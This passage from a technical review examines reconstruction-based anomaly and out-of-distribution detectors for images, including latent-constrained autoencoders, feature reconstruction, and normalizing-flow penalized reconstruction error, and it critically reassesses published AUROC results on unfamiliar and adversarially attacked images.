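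The latent penalty would be lowest if every image had the same code, but then the network could not reconstruct the images. The weight λ balances the penalty against reconstruction error. With λ = 100, a network trained on 7s reconstructed them as near-copies of a few standard 7s. The main experiments used λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

All the networks in this table have the same encoder and decoder design:

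| Training | Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 94.2% | 59.0% |
| VAE | Reconstruction and KL terms | 96.9% | 58.6% |
| Learned code density | Reconstruction error | 94.9% | 60.3% |
| Learned code density | Code probability | 92.6% | 62.7% |
| Learned code density | Both | 97.5% | 64.1% |

A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. The constrained network beats it by only 0.7 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10 when scored by reconstruction error alone. Adding the code probability to the score adds another 2.6 and 3.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the code at test time, as Denouden and colleagues did with Mahalanobis distance, although the constraint may also make the code probability more useful.

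### Perturbing codes during training

Another way to deal with gaps is to push codes into them during training and make the decoder return the original normal image. Khazaie, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection with Adversarially Learned Perturbations of Latent Space*, call their version ALPS. A second network, the distorter, looks at the image and produces a shift δ(x) for its code. Both networks use the same quantity:

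‖x − d(e(x) + δ(x))‖²

The autoencoder learns to reduce the reconstruction error, while the distorter learns to increase it by shifting the latent code. The distorter is updated less often so that it does not overwhelm the autoencoder. The shift is also applied when scoring new images, in the hope that the autoencoder has learned to undo it only for normal ones. Penalized reconstruction error, by contrast, shifts the code only at test time.

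On MNIST, the plain autoencoder reached 95.4%, adding random noise to the code raised this to 96.0%, and the learned shift raised it to 97.7%. The comparison somewhat favors ALPS, because Khazaie and colleagues reported the best of three scores for it (with the shift, without it, and an average). They also used 150 anomalies to decide when to stop training, which a designer without examples of anomalies could not do. On Fashion-MNIST, ALPS reached 92.9%, about the same as the 92.8% they list for a one-class support vector machine, a much older method that draws a boundary around the normal data.

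### The same design for unfamiliar and adversarial images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Regularized Generative Dual Adversarial Network For Abnormal Detection*, used one design and one score for both problems. It has two autoencoders. The first, G, rebuilds an image x from a code of 100 numbers, and a discriminator compares its output with real images. The second, A, has the same layers but its own weights. It learns to rebuild real images well and the first autoencoder's outputs badly, by minimising

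‖x − A(x)‖₁ − 0.4 · ‖G(x) − A(G(x))‖₁

where the subscript 1 means that the norm adds up absolute differences. The second autoencoder therefore acts as another discriminator. Chen and colleagues added it because training against a single discriminator is often unstable. A further term keeps its code for G(x) close to the first autoencoder's code for x.

Two terms act directly on the first autoencoder's code. The first increases the mutual information between image and code, a measure of how much the code reveals about the image. A small network estimates it by learning to distinguish an image paired with its own code from an image paired with another image's code, which is easier when the codes reveal more. The second is the KL term of a VAE. The two terms conflict because the first favors distinctive codes and the second makes codes more alike.

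To score an image, the detector passes it through both autoencoders and measures how far the result is from the original:

s(x) = ‖x − A(G(x))‖₁

For unfamiliar images, the design reached 98.5% on one-class MNIST and 99.5% on Fashion-MNIST, against 97.7% and 92.4% for *OCGAN*. The adversarial test used photographs of stop signs and four attacks on a classifier:

- The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.
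- FGSM changes every pixel once, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
- BIM repeats FGSM in smaller steps, much like PGD.
- DeepFool treats the classifier's boundary as locally flat and looks for a short step across it.

| Attack | Plain convolutional autoencoder | Best other method | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 79.1% | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| FGSM | 36.7% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
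| BIM | 45.1% | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| DeepFool | 36.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% |

The lead over the plain autoencoder is nearly 50 points for FGSM and DeepFool, but the lead over the best other method in each row is only 1.6 to 6.2 points. For the last three attacks, that method is a one-class classifier that does not reconstruct the image.

The plain autoencoder's scores are also strange. A faint attack should leave an image's reconstruction error almost unchanged, giving an AUROC near 50%, and a strong one should raise both, so neither explains the 36.7%. The one-class support vector machine did even worse, with 19.9%, 19.9% and 18.6% on FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. Reversing its ranking would give about 80%, not far behind the new design. Perhaps the attacked images differ from the others in some simple way, such as how they were processed or which stop signs the researchers attacked. If so, the test measures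 something besides sensitivity to attacks.

The Boundary test set may also be small. Park and colleagues describe it as 270 normal stop signs and 20 attacked ones. With only 20 attacked images, AUROC drops by five points if one of them moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Chen and colleagues also added the parts one at a time:

| Parts | MNIST | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 51.0% | 19.4% |
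| With a discriminator | 53.1% | 40.3% |
| With a second autoencoder | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| With the mutual-information and KL terms | 98.5% | 92.1% |

The loss terms on the latent code add 1.3 points on MNIST and 2.7 on stop signs, while the second autoencoder adds over 44 points on each. However, the single-autoencoder baseline is suspiciously weak. Other researchers' ordinary autoencoders reached about 95% on one-class MNIST, and the plain autoencoder in the previous table reached 79.1% on the Boundary Attack. The second autoencoder would probably have added much less to a sound baseline.

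None of these experiments tested one trained detector on both kinds of anomaly. The networks trained on digits and objects were tested on out-of-distribution images, and the network trained on stop signs was tested only on adversarial ones. The results show that the same design can work on both problems, but not that one detector could handle a mixture of the two.

### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

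A network's features are the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an image. Two pictures of the same truck taken from slightly different positions can differ in most pixels and still have similar features. A detector can therefore compare the features of an image with those of its reconstruction, or reconstruct the features instead of the pixels.

Like Perera and colleagues, Park and colleagues want every code in a cube to decode to a normal image. To avoid squeezing normal codes together, they use a discriminator to train the codes to stay inside the cube rather than cutting them off at the edge. The method relies on the encoder placing unfamiliar images in the same cube, where they decode to normal images. A Mahalanobis score instead needs the encoder to place unfamiliar images far from normal ones.

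Their score compares features from the last hidden layer of the image discriminator. One version adds up the absolute differences, and the other measures the angle between the two sets of features after subtracting each set's mean. The table gives the results on one-class CIFAR-10, with each row changing the training and each column changing the score:

| Training | Pixel error | Feature difference | Feature angle |
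|---|---|---|---|
| Codes cut off at the edge | 63.2% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Codes trained to stay inside | 63.2% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Also trained to match features | 64.7% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| Also trained to recover random codes | 63.5% | 71.2% | 74.1% |

Constraining the latent code during training makes almost no difference when the score uses pixel error. When the score uses features, replacing the hard cut-off adds 2.8 points and training on random codes adds 1.4. Switching the fully trained network from pixel error to feature angle adds 10.7 points. This gain doesn't depend on class labels, since the discriminator was trained on only one class of real images.

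On the stop signs, the feature difference did better than the angle (92.9% against 87.7%). A designer would need some example anomalies to know which measure to use.

Zhou reconstructs a classifier's features instead of the image's pixels. Compressing the code as far as possible should leave few gaps in the latent space, but a code that small cannot hold the details of a photograph. The classifier's features contain fewer details that are irrelevant to its classes, so a small code is more likely to preserve those features.

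Zhou's encoder turns the classifier's features into a score for each class and then into probabilities, as the classifier itself has learned to do. With ten classes, the code is a list of ten probabilities. The constraint is the usual classification loss, which pushes the correct class's probability toward one. The codes of normal images therefore lie close to the few points where one probability is one and the rest are zero. One decoder rebuilds the class scores from the probabilities and another rebuilds the features from the class scores, so each reverses only part of the compression. The final detection score combines the two reconstruction errors with the largest probability.

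Ordinary distance works badly on such features because classifiers tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. Suppose a normal image has features of length 10 and an error of 1.5, while an unfamiliar one has features of length 3 and an error of 0.9. The unfamiliar image looks more normal because its error is lower. Zhou divides each error by the length of the original features, which gives 0.15 for the normal image and 0.30 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image correctly gets the higher score.

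Zhou modified the method of Abati and colleagues step by step, using CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The averages below are over five anomalous datasets: cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, and the scene dataset iSUN.

| Version | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild pixels, learned code density | 86.3% | 70.0% |
| Rebuild features instead | 57.4% | 7.5% |
| Divide error by feature length | 96.5% | 94.8% |
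| Constrain codes with class labels | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Use two decoders and the combined score | 98.6% | 97.9% |

Features and the corrected distance together add 10.2 points. Changing the constraint adds 0.7, and part of that may come from the new encoder. None of the versions removes the constraint, but Zhou also varied its weight. With one decoder, reducing the weight improved AUROC at first and then quickly made it worse, so some constraint helped. The version with two decoders was much less sensitive to the weight.

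One of Zhou's headline results is an FPR95 of 0.2% on CIFAR-100 against cropped TinyImageNet. It comes from a variant without the constant that keeps scores from collapsing to zero. The same variant has an AUROC of 91.3%, which is inconsistent with that FPR95. If a threshold accepts 95% of normal images and only 0.2% of anomalies, AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%. Many tied scores at zero could have distorted the FPR95 calculation. The version with the constant, shown in the last row of the table, has an FPR95 of 1.5% on this pair.

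The method also depends on a confident classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and resized LSUN as the anomalies, AUROC was 99.7% with one type of classifier and 97.2% with another. Zhou turned off weight decay, a standard way of keeping a network's weights small, to make the classifiers more confident. Doing so cut the second type's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%.

More recent detectors also rebuild features, and they can still copy anomalies. *Dinomaly* (2024) attributes this to training on many classes at once, since a decoder that learns to rebuild highly varied normal images may also rebuild abnormal ones. It uses dropout in the bottleneck, randomly switching off some units during training so that the decoder has to restore normal features from a damaged code. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) keeps dropout rather than training on artificial defects, which may not resemble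 the anomalies in other datasets. *SwinAD* (2026), a detector for industrial images, uses dropout for the same reason.

*ShortcutBreaker* (2025) argues that noise often fails to prevent copying in complex settings, and adds a layer with fewer dimensions than the features. This layer can't copy every possible input, but it may still copy some anomalies, because Bouman and Heskes's result for linear autoencoders applies to features as well as pixels.

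### How much comes from class labels

A method that reconstructs a classifier's features relies indirectly on class labels, because the classifier was trained with them. On one-class CIFAR-10, the method of Abati and colleagues reached 64% from pixels and 72% from the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself, it reached 99%. Abati and colleagues call this last test unfair, because the classifier had already learned to separate the normal class from the classes that served as anomalies. They meant the result as an upper limit on what better features could achieve.

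In Zhou's tests, the labels cover only the normal classes, so using them is fair, but their contribution still needs to be separated from that of reconstruction. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison. It uses an ordinary autoencoder that rebuilds pixels, with no constraint on its code. A separate classifier computes features for the image and for its reconstruction, and the distance between the two sets of features is the reconstruction error. The full score adds the distance from the image's features to the nearest class centre, which comes from the labels.

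One version, READ-MD, uses an existing classifier and Mahalanobis distance. The other, READ-ED, trains a new classifier and uses Euclidean distance. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the averages over nine anomalous datasets were:

| Score | READ-MD, AUROC | READ-MD, FPR95 | READ-ED, AUROC | READ-ED, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 75.4% | 55.3% | 59.1% | 78.7% |
| Distance to nearest class | 90.2% | 46.3% | 97.2% | 13.7% |
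| Both | 90.8% | 37.6% | 97.5% | 12.4% |

Reconstruction adds only 0.6 and 0.3 points of AUROC, but it cuts READ-MD's FPR95 (here, the share of anomalies accepted as normal) by 8.7 points. So it catches some images that the class distance misses.

Jiang and colleagues also found that their autoencoder rebuilt simple images too well, even when they measured the error in features. They estimated each image's complexity by how much lossless compression shrank it. They halved the reconstruction error if the complexity fell within the middle 90% of the training images, and otherwise left it unchanged. This raised READ-MD's average AUROC from 90.8% to 92.3%. Slightly changing each image before scoring it, a technique borrowed from ODIN, then raised the average to 93.4%.

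With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, READ-ED averages 99.4% on the five anomalous datasets that both papers use, without constraining the code. Zhou's method averages 99.6% with its better classifier. The papers use different classifiers, and some of the images differ too. Jiang and colleagues removed a black border from the cropped pictures, while Zhou used the released versions, where a detector might respond to the border. Still, a latent constraint isn't necessary for scores this high on these datasets.

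Near-OOD images remain hard to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, READ-MD reached an AUROC of only 79.2%, slightly below the 79.7% of an earlier detector that used Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class without reconstruction. READ-ED reached 90.8%, compared with 90.7% for the best earlier classifier of the same kind. With the datasets swapped, READ-MD's AUROC is printed as 69.3%, but the average below it is correct only if the figure is 59.3%. Zhou did not test either direction.

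## How does penalized reconstruction error work?

The penalized reconstruction error (PRE) of Osada and colleagues is the distance between an image and the reconstruction a normalizing flow produces after the image's latent code is shifted. Part of that distance comes from the shift, and the rest comes from rounding errors, which occur even without a shift.

The shift works whenever an anomaly's code has an unusual length. The case for the unshifted error is weaker because, although it separated anomalies from normal CIFAR-10 images well in the reported experiments, the explanation of why it should do so has several gaps.

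### A network that runs in both directions

A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible steps that turns an image x of d numbers (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image) into a code z = f(x) of the same size. Running the steps backward turns the code back into the image, x = f⁻¹(z).

Training shapes the codes of normal images into a standard Gaussian cloud, in which each number varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The loss comes from the change-of-variables formula, which *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) gives in this form:

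log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

Here p(z) is the Gaussian density of the code, J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and |det J| is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x. Training raises log p(x) for the training images. The first term pulls their codes toward the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest, and the second term pushes the codes apart.

Osada and colleagues use Glow, which does most of its work in coupling steps. A coupling step splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a alone and replaces b with

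b · s(a) + t(a)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks that compute a scale and an offset. To undo the step, the flow subtracts t(a) and divides by s(a). It still has a, so it can compute both again, and neither s nor t has to be invertible. Glow mixes the numbers between coupling steps so that no part of the image stays unchanged.

### How rounding errors grow

Mathematically, f⁻¹(f(x)) equals x, so an unshifted code should give no reconstruction error. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits (about seven in single precision), so each step introduces a small rounding error that later steps can magnify.

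Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an "image" of two numbers, both equal to 1. The coupling step leaves the first number alone, multiplies the second by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. The second number becomes 0.223456789, and the inverse step recovers it:

(0.223456789 − 0.123456789) / 0.1 = 1

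Each time the step is repeated, the influence of the starting value shrinks tenfold. After eight steps, starting from 2 instead of 1 would change the result by only 0.00000001, which is too small to show up reliably in single precision. Inverting the eight steps means dividing by 0.1 eight times, which multiplies any error by 100 million. A rounding error of 0.00000001 therefore becomes an error of 1, as large as the original number. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse. In image networks it can produce infinite pixel values.

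The relevant property of the inverse is its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f⁻¹), the largest factor by which f⁻¹ can stretch the distance between two codes. A bound on the reconstruction error then follows in three steps:

1. The exact code is z, but the computer obtains z + δ_z, where δ_z is the rounding error of the forward pass.
2. If the inverse were exact, it would turn this code into an image at most Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δ_z‖ away from x.
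3. The computed inverse has a rounding error of its own, δ_x, which can add at most ‖δ_x‖ to the distance.

If x̂ is the image that the computer ends up with, then

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

Osada and colleagues apply this bound locally, so Lip(f⁻¹) describes the stretching near one particular code and can differ from image to image.

They also cite a reason to expect strong stretching somewhere in the network. A flow can bend and stretch space but not tear it, so it can't turn a single Gaussian cloud exactly into a set of images with holes or separate pieces. To approximate such a set, it has to stretch some regions enormously.

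### Why normal codes have nearly the same length

The penalty relies on the fact that a standard Gaussian vector with many dimensions has a length of about √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The square of one standard Gaussian number averages 1, so the squares of d such numbers add up to about d, and the vector's length is the square root of that sum. For CIFAR-10, d is 3072, so the length is about 55.43.

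The lengths also vary little. Each square has a variance of 2, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 78 when d is 3,072. Most codes therefore have a squared length between 2,994 and 3,150, or a length between 54.7 and 56.1. The standard deviation of the length stays at about 0.7 however large d becomes, so the codes occupy a thin shell, known as the Gaussian annulus.

Hardly any codes land near the origin, even though the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than on the shell. *SCOPED* (2025), which applies the idea to diffusion models, points out that typical outcomes need not be the most probable ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is very unlikely to occur.

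Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use this to explain why a generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than its own training data. They argue that a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability, instead of whether its density is high. They test typicality through the model's likelihoods. In a flow's code space there is a simpler version, which scores an image by the distance of its code from the shell:

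T(x) = | ‖z‖ − √d |

Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes one based on the squared difference between ‖z‖² and d.

Some anomalies lie far from the shell. Osada and colleagues attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a strength of 8/256, and the median length of the resulting codes was 63.87, about 12 standard deviations from 55.43. They calculate that a Gaussian vector has less than a 1 in 2⁵⁸ chance of being that long.

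### The shift and the score

PRE turns this atypicality into a movement of the code. Osada and colleagues define

ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ( (‖z‖ − √d) / √d )²

The fraction is the code's distance from the shell divided by the shell's radius. The sign makes the shift point toward the shell, which shortens codes that are too long and lengthens those that are too short. The researchers compare this to an elastic force, although a simple spring pulls in proportion to the distance, while this penalty grows with the square of the distance.

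The full score is

R_ξ(x) = ‖ x − f⁻¹( z + λ · ξ(z) · z/‖z‖ ) ‖

The vector z/‖z‖ has length 1 and points from the origin toward the code, so the code moves along the line that joins them. λ controls how far it moves. Osada and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet and ILSVRC2012, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With λ = 0, the score is just the flow's rounding error.

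For the median PGD-8 code on CIFAR-10, the calculation is:

- The code is 63.87 − 55.43 = 8.44 too long.
- Relative to the radius, that is 8.44 / 55.43 = 0.152.
- The square is 0.0232.
- Multiplying by λ = 50 gives a shift of 1.16 toward the shell.

The code ends up with a length of 62.71, having moved only about a seventh of the distance to the shell. The penalty makes the decoder start from the wrong point in latent space instead of repairing the code.

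| Code in the CIFAR-10 flow | Length | Distance from the shell | Shift at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly typical | 55.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, one standard deviation too long | 56.13 | 0.71 | 0.008 inward |
| Invented example, too short | 50.00 | 5.43 | 0.48 outward |
| Median PGD-8 image | 63.87 | 8.44 | 1.16 inward |

Squaring the distance from the shell keeps the penalty small for normal images. The PGD-8 code is about 12 times as far from the shell as the normal code in the second row, but it moves about 140 times as far. The CW attack at confidence 0 produces codes whose lengths almost completely overlap with those of normal images. These codes also move by only about a hundredth, so the penalty barely helps distinguish them from normal codes.

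A shift in the code must change the image. Behrmann and colleagues show that if f stretches distances by a factor of at most Lip(f), then f⁻¹ shrinks them by at most the same factor. Two codes 1.16 apart must therefore come from images at least 1.16 / Lip(f) apart. Rounding aside, this gives PRE a guaranteed minimum for any code off the shell. The minimum may be tiny if Lip(f) is large, and it doesn't guarantee that an anomaly will score higher than a normal image.

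Osada and colleagues also measured the effect by moving the codes of 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images along the same line by amounts from −11 to 11, in steps of 0.2. The reconstruction error grew in proportion to the size of the shift, whether the code moved toward the origin or away from it. Images from CelebA gave similar results. The direction of the penalty therefore matters little, and a detector that pushed atypical codes away from the shell would probably work about as well.

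### Does the unshifted error have to be higher for anomalies?

The penalty doesn't help detect an anomaly whose latent code has a typical length, so PRE must rely on the flow's ordinary reconstruction error to detect such an image. Osada and colleagues give one explanation for anomalies close to the data manifold and another for those far from it.

The argument for this method is that the density of natural images drops abruptly from very high to almost zero near the manifold. A flow that models such a drop must have a large Lipschitz constant there, so it will magnify the rounding errors of an image just off the manifold. The constant should be smaller for an image on the manifold, and so should the error.

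However, the inequality gives only an upper limit on the error. The error can be small even when Lip(f⁻¹) is large, because the rounding error may not point in a direction that the inverse stretches. In the two-number example, the inverse multiplies an error in the second number by 100 million but leaves an error in the first unchanged. The lower limit that makes the deliberate shift effective helps little here, since ‖δ_z‖ may be tiny and the inverse pass's own error could cancel the effect of δ_z.

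The other half of the argument, that normal images are safe, can also fail. Behrmann and colleagues trained flows on CelebA faces stored with 32 brightness levels. They spread each level over a small range of values during training, so every point in that range counted as normal data. They then used PGD to search within the range for versions of a training image that the flow would rebuild badly. No pixel could change by more than half a level, or about 4/256. Reconstruction errors exploded in both flows with Glow-style coupling steps, although the altered image looked the same as the original.

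One of those two flows restricted the scale s(a) to between 0.5 and 1. Osada and colleagues use the same restriction to limit the Lipschitz constants and make the network more stable. Their design therefore suppresses the large Lipschitz constants that their explanation depends on. The design and the explanation can be compatible if the restriction reduces the errors of normal images more than those of anomalies, but the inequality gives no reason to expect that.

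The restriction doesn't remove the problem either. Dividing by a scale of at least 0.5 can at most double an error, but the CIFAR-10 network has 96 coupling steps, and doubling the error at every step would multiply it by 2⁹⁶, or nearly 10²⁹. *Embracing the chaos* (2023), a study of numerical error in flows, points out that bounds built up layer by layer grow exponentially with the length of the flow. A real network is unlikely to come near that figure. Behrmann and colleagues say that these bounds tend to be loose and are mainly useful for comparing designs.

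Osada and colleagues accept that Lip(f⁻¹) may not be large for anomalies far from the manifold, such as random noise. They argue instead that an atypical code has an extremely small density p(z), and that numbers this small lose significant digits, causing rounding errors that raise the reconstruction error.

This explanation does not fit the calculation. The inverse map subtracts, divides and mixes the numbers in the code. It never computes p(z), so a loss of digits in p(z) cannot affect the rebuilt image. Normal codes would also have the same problem. In 3,072 dimensions, the density of a perfectly typical code is about 10⁻¹⁸⁹³, while the smallest positive number that double precision can store is about 10⁻³²⁴. (Programs avoid this by working with log p(z).)

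A more plausible explanation would be that the network handles larger numbers for adversarial images, and larger numbers have larger rounding errors. The size of the code can't account for much, because the median PGD-8 code is only 15% longer than a normal one. But the values between the network's steps could be much larger. Behrmann and colleagues note that one part of a flow can produce large values that a later part cancels out.

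Their analysis of the training loss gives a better reason to expect higher errors on unfamiliar images. The term log |det J| is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which f stretches or shrinks space in d different directions. If f shrinks one direction to a thousandth, the sum falls by 6.9, whereas doubling another direction adds only 0.7. Training therefore discourages strong shrinking, which the inverse would have to undo by strong stretching. But it does so only around the training images, and elsewhere the stability of the inverse depends on the network.

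### What the measurements show

Behrmann and colleagues measured the unshifted error of two flows trained on CIFAR-10. One was a Glow network, though not the one that Osada and colleagues trained. The other was a Residual Flow, whose design limits the stretching in both directions. They tested 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset:

| Images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, mean error of the others | Residual Flow, mean error |
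|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| TinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | none left | 0.0072 |

So the unshifted score rests on an empirical pattern, even if the theory doesn't establish it. Glow reconstructed the CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, failed completely on noise, and failed on a quarter or more of the images in three sets of unfamiliar photographs. The mean error on the remaining photographs was over a thousand times higher than on CIFAR-10, although a few very bad reconstructions could account for much of that mean.

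The exception is images of house numbers, which Glow reconstructed slightly better than its training images, so its unshifted reconstruction error would detect them poorly.

The pattern also depends on the type of flow. The Residual Flow rebuilt noise and textures better than it rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, and scenes about equally well. Its inverse has no direct formula and must be approximated in repeated steps, so some of its error may come from stopping early. Behrmann and colleagues treat exploding inverses as a fault and recommend Residual Flows because they avoid it. But a detector that uses the explosions as its signal could work less well with a more stable flow.

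Numerical precision also matters. Double precision would make each rounding error about 500 million times smaller without changing the network or the image. Unless the inverse still overflowed, the unshifted error would shrink greatly and the images might not keep the same ranking, while the deliberate shift would stay almost the same.

### What the length of a code leaves out

Osada and colleagues present PRE partly as a remedy for a weakness of the typicality test, which judges a code only by its length. For example, the five-number code [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0] has exactly the typical length, but they say its first number makes it extremely improbable, so a detector should perhaps flag it.

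The example doesn't support this. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the vector's length, so this code has the same density as [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] or any other code of length √5. The first number isn't especially rare either. A standard Gaussian number is at least √5 (about 2.24) from zero about 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five such numbers is that far out about 12% of the time.

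The idea behind the example is sound, though, and is clearer in higher dimensions. A code with one entry of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros would have a typical length, and therefore a typical density, but its entries would look nothing like 3,072 independent draws from a Gaussian.

PRE does not check for such a pattern. Osada and colleagues emphasize that the reconstruction error uses the whole code and not just its length, but this does not test whether the code is unusual. An exact inverse would turn the strange code back into its image with zero error.

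The total length of a code can hide differences between its parts. When CIFAR-10 codes were split into parts of 2,688 and 384 numbers, images attacked with CW at confidence 0 had a first part that was longer than normal and a second that was slightly shorter, and the differences cancelled out in the total. For example, parts of length 52.0 and 19.2 give a total of 55.4, the same as the expected lengths of 51.8 and 19.6. Measuring the two parts separately would preserve some of this difference, but the penalty in PRE uses only the total.

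Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, suggest another reason that SVHN's images of house numbers have codes of roughly typical length: the images' unfamiliarity lengthens their codes, while their simplicity happens to shorten them by a similar amount. They trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images whose complexity they could control, for instance by smoothing photographs or adding noise. Simpler images, meaning those that lossless compression shrank more, had shorter codes. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the typicality test had an AUROC of 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

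Their results for noise fit this account. They averaged random noise over square blocks of increasing size, from single pixels up to the whole image, which becomes one plain colour:

| Block width in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the typicality test | 100% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 100% |

Raw noise has codes far outside the shell, and very smooth noise has codes inside it. As the noise gets smoother, its codes evidently pass through the shell, and at a smoothing width of 4 they tend to be even closer to it than the codes of normal images. The penalty in PRE would be smallest for noise smoothed at about this width.

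The same study may help explain why Glow rebuilds house numbers so well. In the flows where the volume term log |det J| can vary, it was larger for simpler images. Around those images f expands space more, so f⁻¹ shrinks it more, along with any rounding errors, when averaged over directions. The inverse could still stretch some directions, but the result suggests that the flow's unshifted error may favor smooth images, as an autoencoder's does. House numbers should be a hard case for PRE because they have a typical code length and a low rounding error, but Osada and colleagues did not include them in their tests of it.

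The 2024 study addresses the problem by measuring complexity as well as code density. A simple statistical model learns which combinations of the two are common among normal images. With Glow, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 47.9% to 91.5%, but lowered it on CelebA from 89.5% to 83.2%.

Another option is to test whether the numbers in a single code look like independent draws from the bell curve. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use two tests for this in *The Signal in the Noise*. The first sorts the numbers and compares them with the bell curve. The second looks for regular patterns across the code, which independent draws would not have. An image's score is the higher of its two ranks relative to normal images, so failing either test is enough to flag it.

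They used a continuous flow, which transforms the image gradually instead of in separate steps. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was:

| Anomalous images | Likelihood | Typicality of the likelihood | Both tests on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% |

The 79.0% does not contradict the 47.9% above, because the typicality score here measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average rather than how far its code is from the shell. The improvement on SVHN shows that codes can contain evidence that a single summary number misses. The method also has trouble with smooth images, because large areas of plain background leave visible patches in the code even when the image comes from CIFAR-10. PRE's formula does not require the shift to depend on length, so a score like this one could set the size of the shift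 instead.

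## Which images did penalized reconstruction error detect, and how strong is the evidence?

Penalized reconstruction error (PRE) had an AUROC of at least 92% on every kind of anomaly Osada and colleagues tested, including faint attacks that an ordinary autoencoder missed entirely. The results for unfamiliar photographs are fairly convincing, although some of the published figures contradict each other. The results for attacks are harder to trust because the score on one attack is higher than should have been possible.

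### The tests

Each test mixed 1,024 normal images with 1,024 anomalous ones. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet or ILSVRC2012, and a Glow flow trained on the same dataset scored them. The ILSVRC2012 images were much larger than the others, at 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers found that randomly shifting and flipping the training images was essential, but they don't say how much worse the detector was without this.

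The anomalies were photographs from other datasets (CelebA faces, three kinds of LSUN scene and, for CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet), images altered by PGD and CW attacks at two strengths each, and random noise. The noise was either raw or averaged over small blocks.

PRE had nine competitors. The typicality test and three likelihood scores used Glow flows, and four other methods used the outputs of the classifier under attack. The ninth was an autoencoder with a code of 256 numbers. The table gives AUROC for the scores that matter most here, averaged over datasets where a row covers several:

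| Normal images | Anomalous images | Autoencoder | Typicality test | Flow error, no penalty | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other photographs (5 sets) | 63.2% | 88.1% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| | PGD, strength 2/256 | 50.7% | 75.2% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| | PGD, strength 8/256 | 61.8% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| | CW, confidence 0 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| | CW, confidence 10 | 50.1% | 54.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
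| | Noise (2 sets) | 99.8% | 77.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| | **All 11 sets** | 66.2% | 79.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Other photographs (4 sets) | 23.1% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| | PGD, strength 2/256 | 49.9% | 83.5% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| | PGD, strength 8/256 | 52.1% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| | CW, confidence 0 | 50.0% | 51.9% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| | CW, confidence 10 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
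| | Noise (2 sets) | 82.9% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| | **All 10 sets** | 46.0% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 97.4% |

The autoencoder did about as well as guessing at detecting the faint attacks, which is expected because its usual reconstruction errors are much larger than the attacker's changes to the images.

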